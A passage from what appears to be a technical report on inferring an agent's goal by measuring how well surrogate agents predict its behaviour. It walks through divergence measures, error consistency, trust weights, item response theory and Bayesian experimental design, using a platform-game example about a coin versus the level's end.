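where $J$ is the system's average total reward. If a random policy earns 2, the best known policy earns 10 and the target earns 8, the target scores 0.75. If someone later finds a policy that earns 14, the target's score falls to 0.5 although its play has not changed. All systems therefore need the same reference policies.

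Planners with the same average reward can also differ in style. A surrogate that always earns 5 has the same average as a target that earns 0 half the time and 10 the other half. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead compares whole distributions of reward, which works even for planners of completely different kinds. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, like the two above. The distance does not show which planner does better, so the paper combines it with a signed comparison.

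The share of optimal actions counts all mistakes equally. An agent that makes 99 optimal moves and then steps into lava scores 99%. In environments small enough to solve exactly, investigators can also add up the value lost on each move, using the same computation they use to check neutrality.

### Divergence between action probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the target's action probabilities $P$ with the surrogate's probabilities $Q$ in one state:

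$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose the target jumps with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, and the surrogate's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.23 with the target first and 0.31 with the surrogate first. For goal inference, the target should come first, because the divergence is then the average log-likelihood lost by predicting the target's actions with the surrogate's probabilities instead of the target's own.

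If the surrogate assigns zero probability to an action the target takes, the divergence is infinite. This happens easily when investigators estimate probabilities by counting actions. Adding a small constant to every probability keeps the divergence finite, but its value then depends largely on the constant. If the target waits 5% of the time and the surrogate never does, a constant of $10^{-12}$ gives a divergence of about 1.2 and a constant of $10^{-3}$ gives about 0.15.

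The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing both systems with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. This makes it steadier when the probabilities come from small samples, but it can be small even for the errors that matter most to Bayes' rule. For a target that waits 5% of the time and a surrogate that never waits, it is only about 0.02, yet a single wait would reduce the posterior probability of that surrogate's goal to zero.

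Small differences in individual steps add up over a run. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, give the divergence between the complete runs of agents $i$ and $j$ as

$$K_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_i \sum_{t<T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $T$ is the length of the run, and the average is over runs that agent $i$ makes. A divergence of 0.02 per step is hard to notice, but over 100 steps it comes to 2, which corresponds to a factor of about 7 in the likelihood. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a language-model agent before and after reinforcement learning. The trained agent's individual actions remained plausible under the original model, and the researchers measured the likelihood of complete runs separately.

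Agent $i$ in the formula is the target, so investigators should replay the target's own runs and compute what each surrogate would have done at every step. Fujikawa's group tested a shortcut that scores all agents on one shared set of recorded runs. Across 28 pairs of models, it ranked the pairs by divergence almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.95) but overestimated the divergence by a median factor of 7.5. The shortcut can help investigators choose between surrogates, but it can't measure how far the best one is from the target.

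### Why equal success is not enough

Two agents that succeed equally often can fail at different tasks. Suppose the target and the surrogate for the coin (goal C) both complete 90% of the levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. The target fails when it has to reach a high ledge, and the surrogate fails when it has to time a run past monsters. On a discriminating level with the coin on a high ledge and no monsters, the surrogate gets the coin and the target misses it. Investigators who relied on the equal scores would count the miss as evidence that the target's goal is the right-hand end (goal R).

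Fujikawa and colleagues studied how well similar success rates predict similar behaviour in 100 language models. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they compared action sequences by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Models with similar success rates acted more alike than other pairs, by 0.65 standard deviations. Models with similar action probabilities on recorded runs were closer still, at 0.88. The advantage was much smaller or absent in the other three environments, which differed from the one where they had recorded the probabilities. They used only one run per task, so some of the measured distance is due to chance.

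*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two classifiers with 50% accuracy may fail on completely different examples. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares vision models with people on the same images. One model, SigLIP, was more accurate than people, but the correlation between its successes and the share of people who got each item right was only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. A surrogate can likewise outperform the target overall but predict its failures poorly.

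Investigators can measure whether failures fall on the same tasks with error consistency, an existing score that Goel's group builds on:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of tasks on which both systems succeed or both fail, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their failures were unrelated. If two systems each succeed on 90% of tasks, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%, so an observed match of 82% gives $\kappa = 0$.

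This score counts any two failures as a match, even if one agent fell into a pit and the other ran out of time. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses a stricter measure of how often two systems gave the same wrong answer on items both got wrong, again corrected for chance. On goal-neutral tasks, the equivalent is to check whether the agents made the same mistake in states where both made one.

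Agreement on actions can also be high simply because the task requires those actions. Any two competent agents will open a door that blocks the only way forward. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) criticises existing measures of similarity between agents for mixing such required actions with actions the agent chose freely. Investigators should therefore count agreement only at steps where the agent could have acted differently and still succeeded.

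### Ties, ceilings and floors

Even at those points, two actions may be equally good. If the target always passes a pillar on the left and the surrogate always passes it on the right, both always act optimally, but their agreement is zero. Investigators who use agreement as the score should therefore exclude ties and report these habits separately.

Tied actions still affect the inference, because the likelihood of a path includes them. Suppose the surrogate for C passes pillars on either side with equal probability, while the surrogate for R passes them on the left 90% of the time. Each time the target goes left, the odds of R over C rise by a factor of 1.8, even though the choice has nothing to do with the goal. Giving all the surrogates the same rule for breaking ties removes this effect.

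Systems can also tie because they all fail. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started language models from 12 points at which earlier agents had failed a task, and tried three recovery actions. They ran each combination of model, starting point and action eight times, for a total of 864 runs. When each round tried each action once, the same action or actions came out best in two independent rounds 85.4% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna, a model with a success rate of 1.4%. In every matching comparison, all three actions had tied for best because they had failed in both rounds. The model had not followed the required protocol in more than half of the 864 runs, so many of these failures had little to do with which action was better.

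Investigators who record only whether the target or the surrogate did better on each task cannot distinguish success rates of 90% and 80% from rates of 20% and 10%, so they should record the success rates too.

At the other end, tasks that every system completes give no information about harder ones. They also make error consistency ($\kappa$) unstable. If two systems each fail 2 of 200 tasks, $\kappa$ is about 0 when the failures fall on different tasks, 0.5 when they share one, and 1 when they share both, so one task can change the score from no relation to a moderate one. Terminal-Bench removed such tasks in version 4.0. A goal-neutral benchmark should keep some of them if the discriminating tasks are equally easy, because success by every system is then good evidence that no competence gap matters on the discriminating tasks.

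### Comparing the surrogates with each other

Investigators should also compare the surrogates for different goals with each other, since they should all act alike on neutral tasks. If the neutrality check was sound, any difference comes from how the investigators made the surrogates, such as the amount of training, the levels used in training or the random seed.

A difference in how closely the surrogates play like the target can favour one goal even where the same move serves both goals. Suppose the target pursues the coin, but the surrogate for R has had more training and happens to play more like the target. On each of 50 decisions where the same move serves both goals, the surrogate for R gives the target's action a probability of 0.95 and the surrogate for C gives it 0.90. The ratio for each decision is small, but together they multiply to about 15 to 1 in favour of R. Comparing each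 surrogate's success rate with the target's could easily miss a difference this small.

Some disagreement is normal even between surrogates with the same goal. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, cites a finding that independently trained models disagree about as often as they make errors. If this carries over to planners, two surrogates that each err on 10% of decisions would differ on about 10% of decisions from their random seeds alone. Investigators can measure this baseline by training at least two surrogates for each goal. If the surrogates for C disagree with those for R clearly more often than the surrogates for either goal disagree among themselves, either their training was unequal or the tasks are not neutral.

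Equal amounts of training don't guarantee equal skill. Running right is easier to learn than finding coins in varied places, so after the same number of training steps the surrogate for R may be better at the jumps both surrogates need. The surrogates should therefore match in measured performance on neutral tasks. Even a perfect match between them does not show that they resemble the target, because surrogates built with the same software and training levels may share weaknesses.

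### Consistent and erratic deviation

An agreement score measures how often the target departs from a surrogate's prediction, but not whether it departs in the same way each time. If the target always jumps too early in front of a fast monster, a better surrogate could predict the mistake. If the target jumps early on some runs and late on others, even a perfect surrogate could only predict how often it does each.

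Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by dividing a model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. One version of their method uses squared distances:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q - f\|^2 = \|q - \bar f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f - f\|^2$$

The vector $f$ records the answer in one attempt, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and $\bar f$ is its average over many attempts. The reference $q$ is the correct answer. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". The equation holds for any fixed reference, so investigators can use the surrogate's action probabilities as $q$ and split the target's deviation from the surrogate into the same two terms.

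Two targets can each agree with a surrogate on 80% of two-way decisions but differ from it in different ways. Target A does the opposite of the surrogate in two states out of ten on every run and matches it in the other eight. Target B departs from the surrogate on 20% of runs in every state. The total error is 0.4 for both. All of A's error is bias, while B's consists of 0.08 squared bias and 0.32 variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%. Investigators can tell which kind of target they have only by returning it to the same states many times.

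Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times each per question. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, safety questions, and SWE-bench, where they recorded which software tests each attempt passed. In all these settings, errors became more erratic as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so they also split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The longer attempts were more erratic, even though the two groups had similar accuracy. Long neutral tasks can therefore produce less predictable behaviour than short ones, so for goal inference, the neutral tasks should match the discriminating tasks in length.

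In larger Qwen3 models, a smaller share of the errors on easy questions was erratic. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise with model size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which the researchers interpret to mean that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it over many steps.

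Averaging several o4-mini answers to each question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. Similarly, repeating the target's runs can give investigators a precise estimate of its average behaviour, but it will not remove a consistent difference from the surrogate.

The bias-variance decomposition separates predictable from unpredictable deviation, but investigators need other tests to find the cause. The paper links bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance to accidents, which is too simple for goal-neutral tasks. A model can give the same wrong answer every time because it lacks a piece of knowledge, and a target can miss every high ledge because it never learned the jump. A consistent deviation could also come from a goal that is not on the list.

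### From agreement to a trust weight

To use these results, investigators need to turn them into a number for how far to rely on a surrogate in each domain. A simple illustration starts from the agreement rate. Suppose that in each state the target follows the surrogate with probability $w$ and otherwise chooses at random. When it chooses at random, it still matches the surrogate by chance with probability $c$. The expected agreement $a$ is then $w + (1-w)c$, which gives

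$$w = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

This formula gives the trust weight, which is 1 when the target always does what the surrogate predicts and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It has the same form as error consistency but applies to actions rather than successes and failures.

In the coin example, investigators might score 200 decisions in each of two domains, flat levels and levels with moving obstacles, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Each decision has two options, such as jumping now or waiting, so a random choice matches the surrogate half the time and $c = 0.5$. The target agrees with the surrogate on 195 decisions on flat levels and 160 on levels with moving obstacles.

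| Domain | Agreement | Trust weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat levels | 97.5% | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Moving obstacles | 80% | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 |

The intervals come from the usual approximation for a proportion, divided by $1-c$, so they are twice as wide as the intervals for agreement itself. The real uncertainty is larger because this calculation treats decisions as independent, and decisions from the same level usually aren't. For example, an agent that mistimes one jump may meet the next monster at a bad moment.

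The weight depends heavily on the assumption that the target either follows the surrogate or chooses at random. This assumption describes target B well, since B agrees with the surrogate 80% of the time in every state and a weight of 0.60 is right throughout. Target A has the same overall agreement rate and gets the same weight, but the surrogate predicts it perfectly in eight states out of ten and is always wrong in the other two. A weight of 0.60 is therefore too low in the eight states and much too high in the other two. Splitting the domain helps if investigators can find what the two states where the surrogate fails have in common.

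The value of $c$ is also part of the assumption. Suppose both systems wait on 90% of the decisions and jump on 10%. A target that tossed a fair coin would match the surrogate half the time, but one that waited at random 90% of the time would match it 82% of the time. With $c = 0.82$, the weight on flat levels falls to 0.86 and the weight on moving obstacles to slightly below zero. The result is less sensitive to the choice of $c$ if jumping and waiting are about equally common at the selected decision points.

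A clearly negative weight means that the target does the opposite of what the surrogate predicts more often than chance would explain. Setting the weight to zero is cautious, but the result is worth investigating because it may come from a simple error in how the benchmark records the two actions.

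## Estimating where surrogate predictions can be trusted

A trust weight of 0.95 on flat levels measures how well the surrogate predicts the target agent when the coin is at the right-hand end. The levels that can reveal the target's goal have the coin somewhere else. Investigators can't measure the competence gap on those levels, because a disagreement there could come from a difference in skill or in goals, so they have to predict the gap from the neutral tasks. They describe every task by how much of each skill it demands, fit the surrogate's agreement with the target on neutral tasks as a function of those demands, and use the fit to estimate agreement, with its uncertainty, on each task that can reveal the goal.

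### Describing tasks by their demands

In a platform game, a program can compute a task's demands, such as the highest jump on the route and the number of monsters to pass, from the map. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) uses features of this kind for a competition in which agents look for a reward in a 3D arena. The features are the reward's size, its distance, and its position relative to the agent.

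Tasks without a map need ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) provides rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, a collection called ADeLe. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. Two of the scales measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, features that make it harder without requiring more skill. Goal inference also needs a scale for how unusual a level is, since a target may do well on a level only because that level resembles the training levels.

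A discriminating task needs a separate profile for each candidate goal, because different goals require different routes. If the coin is on a high ledge, the route to the coin (goal C) includes a high jump, but the route to the right-hand end (goal R) may not. If it does not, a competence gap in high jumps undermines the surrogate's prediction for C but not for R.

### Drawing the domains

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the target on 90% of neutral decisions overall, but this average combines 99% agreement in nine tenths of the tasks with only 9% in the remaining tenth, which involve high ledges. With two options per decision, the trust weight is 0.80 overall, 0.98 on the ordinary tasks and −0.82 on the ledge tasks. Cautious investigators would set the ledge weight to zero.

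If the discriminating levels put the coin on high ledges, where the surrogate is wrong 91% of the time, investigators who know only the average will still apply a weight of 0.80. They will expect a target with goal C to depart from the prediction with probability 0.10 instead of 0.91. Each departure will therefore count against C about nine times too heavily, and three independent departures together will count about 750 times too heavily.

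Sorting the disagreements by each demand in turn should reveal the problem, because about 18 of the roughly 20 disagreements in 200 decisions will be at high ledges. Averages hide similar differences in language models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90% on less demanding tests and below 15% on harder ones.

Very narrow domains cause the opposite problem. Five yes-or-no features divide the tasks into 32 domains, leaving about six of the 200 decisions for each. Even if the true agreement is 90% everywhere, at least one domain has about a 40% chance of showing agreement of half or less. A domain with nine agreements in ten decisions has a 95% interval for agreement of roughly 60% to 98%, so its trust weight could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.96. Investigators who find a weak domain by searching the data should confirm it with new runs.

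Domains should be divided by skill, but the visible failure doesn't always show which skill was missing. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) divides the abilities of navigation agents into perception, memory, planning and decision. An agent that fails to recognise a landmark may store a false memory and then plan a bad route. To find the error responsible, the researchers compare each component's output with an expected output. Correcting the faulty outputs repaired between 81% and 97% of the failures. The method requires an agent with separate components whose outputs investigators can read, which many trained networks lack.

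*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, by Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022), describes a way to learn what an agent can do and under what conditions, using only the agent, a simulator and a vocabulary of terms that people use to describe the world. They set the agent random tasks, translate the states it passes through into those terms, and then ask it to get from one chosen state to another to learn what each ability depends on. For example, they found that a game character can defeat a monster when standing next to it. Conditions like this suggest where to draw a boundary between domains, although the method assumes that the world is fully visible and that actions have no random outcomes.

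ADeLe isolates one skill at a time by keeping only the questions where no other demand is rated higher. For natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. The same filter would keep the platform levels where the jump is the hardest part.

### Sharing information between domains

The simplest estimate is a separate average for each domain, which works well when every domain has plenty of runs. When some have few, a hierarchical model can combine each domain's own average with the average of all domains, a method known as partial pooling:

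$$\hat a_d = \lambda_d\,\bar a_d + (1-\lambda_d)\,\mu, \qquad \lambda_d = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_d}$$

Here $\bar a_d$ is the agreement observed over $n_d$ decisions in domain $d$, and $\mu$ is the average across domains. The standard deviation of true agreement between domains is $\tau$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single decision, about 0.09 when agreement is 90%.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.90, $\tau$ is 0.08, and the surrogate agrees with the target on 60% of decisions in one domain. If the 60% comes from 10 decisions, $\lambda_d$ is 0.42 and the estimated agreement rate is 77%. If it comes from 100, $\lambda_d$ is 0.88 and the estimate is 64%. For a domain with no runs, the estimate is 90% with a standard deviation of 8 points, provided the domain is like the others.

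The pooled estimate depends on $\tau$. In the ledge example, with ten equal domains, the true value of $\tau$ is 0.27. If the surrogate agrees on one of ten decisions at the ledges, pooling raises the estimate only from 10% to 19%. Investigators who borrowed a $\tau$ of 0.05 from a more uniform benchmark would get 73%, which would almost hide the weakness. They should therefore estimate $\tau$ from the same systems and check the unpooled averages. Agreement rates near 0% or 100% fit the model better after conversion to log odds.

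### Ability minus difficulty

Domain averages treat all high jumps alike, whatever their height. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, puts ability and difficulty on one scale:

$$P(\text{success}) = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-k(\theta-b)}}$$

The system's ability is $\theta$ and the task's difficulty is $b$. The slope $k$ sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises, and $g$ is the chance of succeeding by luck. The simplest version, the Rasch model, fixes $k$ at 1 and $g$ at 0.

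If the target has an ability of 2 and the surrogate an ability of 1 under the Rasch model, then on a task of difficulty −2 the target succeeds 98% of the time and the surrogate 95%, a gap of 3 points. The gap is 24 points at difficulty 1.5 and 3 points again at difficulty 5, where both nearly always fail. An investigator who measured the gap only on easy tasks and assumed the same gap on harder ones could be badly wrong, even though the difference in ability is constant.

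In its standard form, the theory can't predict results on new tasks, because it learns each task's difficulty from attempts at that task. The *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) points to an extension that can, the linear logistic test model. This model computes difficulty as a weighted sum of the task's demands, so a new task needs only a demand profile. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It describes tasks with a language model's ratings, a language model's numerical representation of the task text, or both. Using both sometimes works better than using either alone.

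These models usually estimate abilities and difficulties from many systems at once, and goal inference may have only one target and a few surrogates. Burden and colleagues avoid this with measurement layouts, which take the demands as given and infer the abilities of a single system. When a task needs several skills and none can make up for another, they multiply the chances of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_j \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-d_j)}}$$

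where $\theta_j$ is the system's ability in skill $j$ and $d_j$ is the task's demand for it. The full model adds terms for noise and for biases such as a preference for turning left.

The gap between a surrogate and its target can be wider on a task that combines skills than on tests of each skill alone. Suppose a task needs jumping and timing, and the target's ability exceeds each demand by 1 while the surrogate's exceeds each by 2. On a separate test of either skill, the target would succeed 73% of the time and the surrogate 88%, a gap of 15 points. On the combined task, they would succeed 53% and 78% of the time, a gap of 24 points.

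Equal success doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, so investigators should also fit a curve of this kind to agreement:

$$P(\text{agree}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\sum_j \beta_j d_j)}}$$

Chance agreement $c$ takes the place of luck. The constant $\alpha$ sets the level of agreement on undemanding tasks, and each $\beta_j$ sets how fast agreement falls as demand $j$ rises. Under the trust weight formula, a task's weight is the fraction $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha-\sum_j \beta_j d_j)})$. If $\alpha$ is 4 and each unit of ledge height subtracts 1, the weight is 0.95 at height 1, 0.73 at height 3 and 0.27 at height 5. A Bayesian fit also gives a range of plausible values for $\alpha$ and each $\beta_j$, and so an interval for every discriminating task. The curve can't go below chance, so it can't represent the high ledges in the earlier example, where the target does the opposite of what the surrogate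 predicts.

### How accurate such predictions have been

Burden and colleagues tested measurement layouts on 68 agents and 69 tasks from the arena competition, repeatedly holding out a fifth of the tasks. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, the method predicted the held-out results better than the agent's average score. For very strong or very weak agents, the average score already predicts most results.

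In a second test, some of the researchers simulated 30 agents with known abilities taking a battery of tests on object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The other researchers tried to infer each agent's abilities from its scores and described about 75% of the agents correctly. They did especially well with agents that had one specific weakness.

One of their errors came from a feature missing from the profile. A simulated agent understood object permanence reliably only in tasks with cups and passed 10% of the others. The model had no feature for task type, so it estimated that the agent lacked object permanence and was also bad at platforms, which appeared in every object-permanence task except those with cups. The typical error for object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 across the 13 agents built only from features in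 the model.

ADeLe provides a larger test, on 15 language models. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings and compared it with two that used the question's text. The scores below are averages weighted toward the more accurate models. Each score is the probability that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

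| Predictor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings outperform the fine-tuned model only on unfamiliar material, which is where investigators inferring goals need the help. The predicted probabilities also stayed close to the observed success rates, with an average error of 0.01 on known tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. But investigators with only a handful of discriminating tasks need to know which particular predictions will fail, and probabilities that are accurate on average are of limited use for that.

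Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models including GPT-4o. This is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 study, so always predicting success would have been right that often.

Prediction accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for the reasoning models. It dropped from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the data, because benchmarks cover different combinations of demands and few questions were hard enough for the best models. They expect better coverage to close most of the difference, but they haven't shown that it would. The shortage of hard questions is probably worse for current models, which are much stronger than o1.

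These results measure whether one system answers a single text question correctly. Goal inference requires predicting whether two systems choose the same action at each step of a long task, and the ADeLe rubrics don't cover navigation. The scores in the table are therefore better evidence that accuracy falls on unfamiliar tasks than of how accurately we could predict agreement.

### Neutral twins

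Investigators can rely less on a fitted curve if they build a neutral twin for each discriminating task. The twin is a goal-neutral task that has the same layout and length and requires the same skills. Investigators run the target and the surrogates on the twin and use the competence gap they measure there.

Suppose a level has the coin on a high ledge halfway along. Cutting the level off just past the ledge would put the coin at the right-hand end, so both goals would require the climb. This twin is shorter than the original level, but it keeps the part of the route that matters for goal C, so it tests the surrogate's prediction for that goal. For goal R, the surrogate predicts that the agent will run past the ledge to the far end. Testing that prediction requires a second twin, the full-length level with the coin moved to the end.

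A twin with few runs gives a wide interval, as a narrow domain does. The partial pooling formula can combine the twin's result with the estimate for the whole domain, where $\mu$ is now the domain's average and $\tau$ is the spread between tasks within it. Investigators can also test the matching by building twins of some neutral tasks and checking how closely the gap on each twin predicts the gap on its original. The comparison still assumes that an agent climbs equally well whichever goal it is pursuing.

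Some discriminating tasks have no neutral twin. If the coin could be anywhere in a maze, an agent with goal C has to search for it, but an agent with goal R does not. Putting the coin at the end makes the task neutral but removes the search, so no neutral task tests how well the target searches for coins. Twins are also impossible when one goal requires the agent to keep a door shut and the other requires it to go through that door. In other cases a twin is possible, but the task is so large or difficult that nobody can verify that the twin is neutral.

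### Trust beyond the tested tasks

Without a twin, investigators have to extrapolate, and their choice of model can determine the prediction. A random forest, which Zhou and colleagues trained on the demand ratings, averages the outcomes of similar training cases, so its forecast stays flat beyond the hardest training case, whereas a logistic curve keeps falling at a rate estimated from easier tasks. To estimate ability, they fit a logistic curve and add an artificial result of zero success at demand level 20, with half the total weight in the fit. The abilities they report above level 5, where their ratings stop, depend partly on that assumption.

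A task can also be unfamiliar even when each of its demands is within the tested range. For example, the neutral tasks might include high ledges and fast monsters but never both in the same task. Measuring the distance to the nearest tested tasks catches such cases, which checking each demand separately would miss. Zhou and colleagues compute each ADeLe question's average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours to remove near-duplicates. Investigators can use the same calculation to flag discriminating tasks with no close neighbours among the neutral ones, but they should first rescale the demands so that those with a large effect on agreement count for more.

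The trust weight should fall as this distance grows, because the fitted relationship is less likely to hold. Suppose it still holds at distance $D$ with probability $e^{-D/\ell}$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly it becomes unreliable, and that otherwise the surrogate predicts no better than chance. The expected weight is then

$$w(D) = w_0\,e^{-D/\ell}$$

where $w_0$ is the weight that the fitted curve gives for the task.

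Investigators can estimate $\ell$ by leaving out whole domains, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its forecasts with the measured weights in the omitted domains. For example, the curve might forecast 0.95 for tasks one demand level beyond those used in the fit, where the measured weight is 0.70, a ratio of 0.74. If every further level multiplies the forecast by the same ratio, a forecast of 0.95 becomes 0.52 at two levels and 0.38 at three. The exponential shape is chosen for convenience, and with enough domains investigators can replace it with the decline they observe.

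An expected weight is accurate for a single decision but can be misleading over a long run. If the relationship has broken down, it has probably done so for every similar decision in the run, so the errors don't average out. With two options per decision, a weight of 0.5 might mean that the surrogate is right about 75% of the time throughout, or that it is equally likely to be almost perfect or no better than chance on the whole task. In the second case, investigators should calculate the likelihood of the whole run under each possibility and average the results, instead of applying 0.5 at every step.

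## Discounting predicted disagreements

Investigators use a trust weight twice. When choosing a task to discriminate between two goals, they use it to discount predicted disagreements where the surrogates predict the target agent badly. After the test, they use it to limit how far the result changes their belief in each goal. They need the first discount to avoid running levels whose results they would then mostly ignore, and the second to avoid reading too much into the results.

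### Expected information gain

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much they are likely to teach. Its standard measure, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a test should bring:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H\big[P(G)\big] - \sum_y P(y\mid\xi)\,H\big[P(G\mid y,\xi)\big]$$

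Here $\xi$ is the test, $y$ is a possible result, and $P(y\mid\xi)$ is the probability of that result, averaged over the goals and weighted by the current belief. $H$ is the entropy of the belief, $-\sum_G P(G)\log_2 P(G)$, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely goals and 0 when the goal is certain.

In the coin example, suppose the investigators start with even odds between the coin (goal C) and the right-hand end (goal R). On flat levels with the coin off the direct route, the surrogates predict a detour to the coin with probability 0.80 under C and 0.20 under R. A detour would raise the probability of C to 80%, and no detour would lower it to 20%. Either result would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. On levels with moving obstacles, the predicted probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the expected gain is 0.71 bits.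 An investigator who trusted the surrogates completely would therefore test on obstacle levels.

This calculation is easy because it has only two results to add up. If the result is the agent's whole path, investigators have to estimate the gain by nesting one simulation inside another. Rainforth's group says this takes a lot of computation and gives biased estimates for any finite sample. A coarse result, such as whether the agent made the detour, is often enough to choose a test, even if the later update uses the whole path.

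*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same idea with an observer who can place one monitor on a map with two possible destinations. A monitor on a square that the best routes to both destinations share will almost certainly go off, but it will reveal little about the agent's destination. A monitor on a square that only one of the routes crosses is informative whether or not it goes off. The observer identifies the shared squares using a model of how the agent travels, and that model can be wrong.

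The same problem affects expected information gain. Rainforth and colleagues point out that a wrong model does harm twice in experimental design, because experimenters use it both to gather data and to interpret them. In bad cases, the procedure gets stuck on similar experiments. When experimenters fit a straight line, for example, the expected gain is always largest at the two ends of the range, so they never test the middle, where they would discover that the relationship is curved. In goal inference, the expected gain is highest on levels where the surrogates disagree most confidently, and on some of those levels a surrogate will be confidently wrong.

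### Two ways to discount a prediction

The first discount rule mixes each surrogate's prediction with an uninformed one:

$$P_w(y\mid G,\xi) = w\,P(y\mid G,\xi) + (1-w)\,u(y)$$

The trust weight $w$ comes from the goal-neutral tasks, and $u$ is a prediction that is the same for every goal, such as 0.5 for each of two results. This rule, like the formula for $w$, assumes that the target either follows the surrogate or acts at random.

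The second rule raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(G\mid y,\xi) \propto P(G)\,P(y\mid G,\xi)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, two observations count as much as one normally would. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) derive this rule from a game between an experimenter and an adversary. The adversary replaces the assumed model with whichever model within a fixed KL divergence of it makes the experiment least informative. The experimenter's best response is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, and the larger the allowed divergence, the lower the power. The researchers treat the power as the experimenter's subjective judgement of trust, made before seeing any data.

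The table applies both rules to the coin example, using the measured weights of 0.95 for flat levels and 0.60 for obstacle levels as $w$ and as $\eta$. The odds are for C over R after one observed detour. To compute the expected gain under the power rule, we raise each surrogate's probabilities to the power and rescale them to sum to 1.

| | No discount | Mixing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat levels: odds after a detour | 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
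| Flat levels: expected gain (bits) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Obstacle levels: odds after a detour | 19 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Obstacle levels: expected gain (bits) | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

On obstacle levels, mixing changes the predictions from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.77 and 0.23. On flat levels, it changes them only from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.785 and 0.215. The flat levels are now slightly more informative, so the investigators choose them over the obstacle levels.

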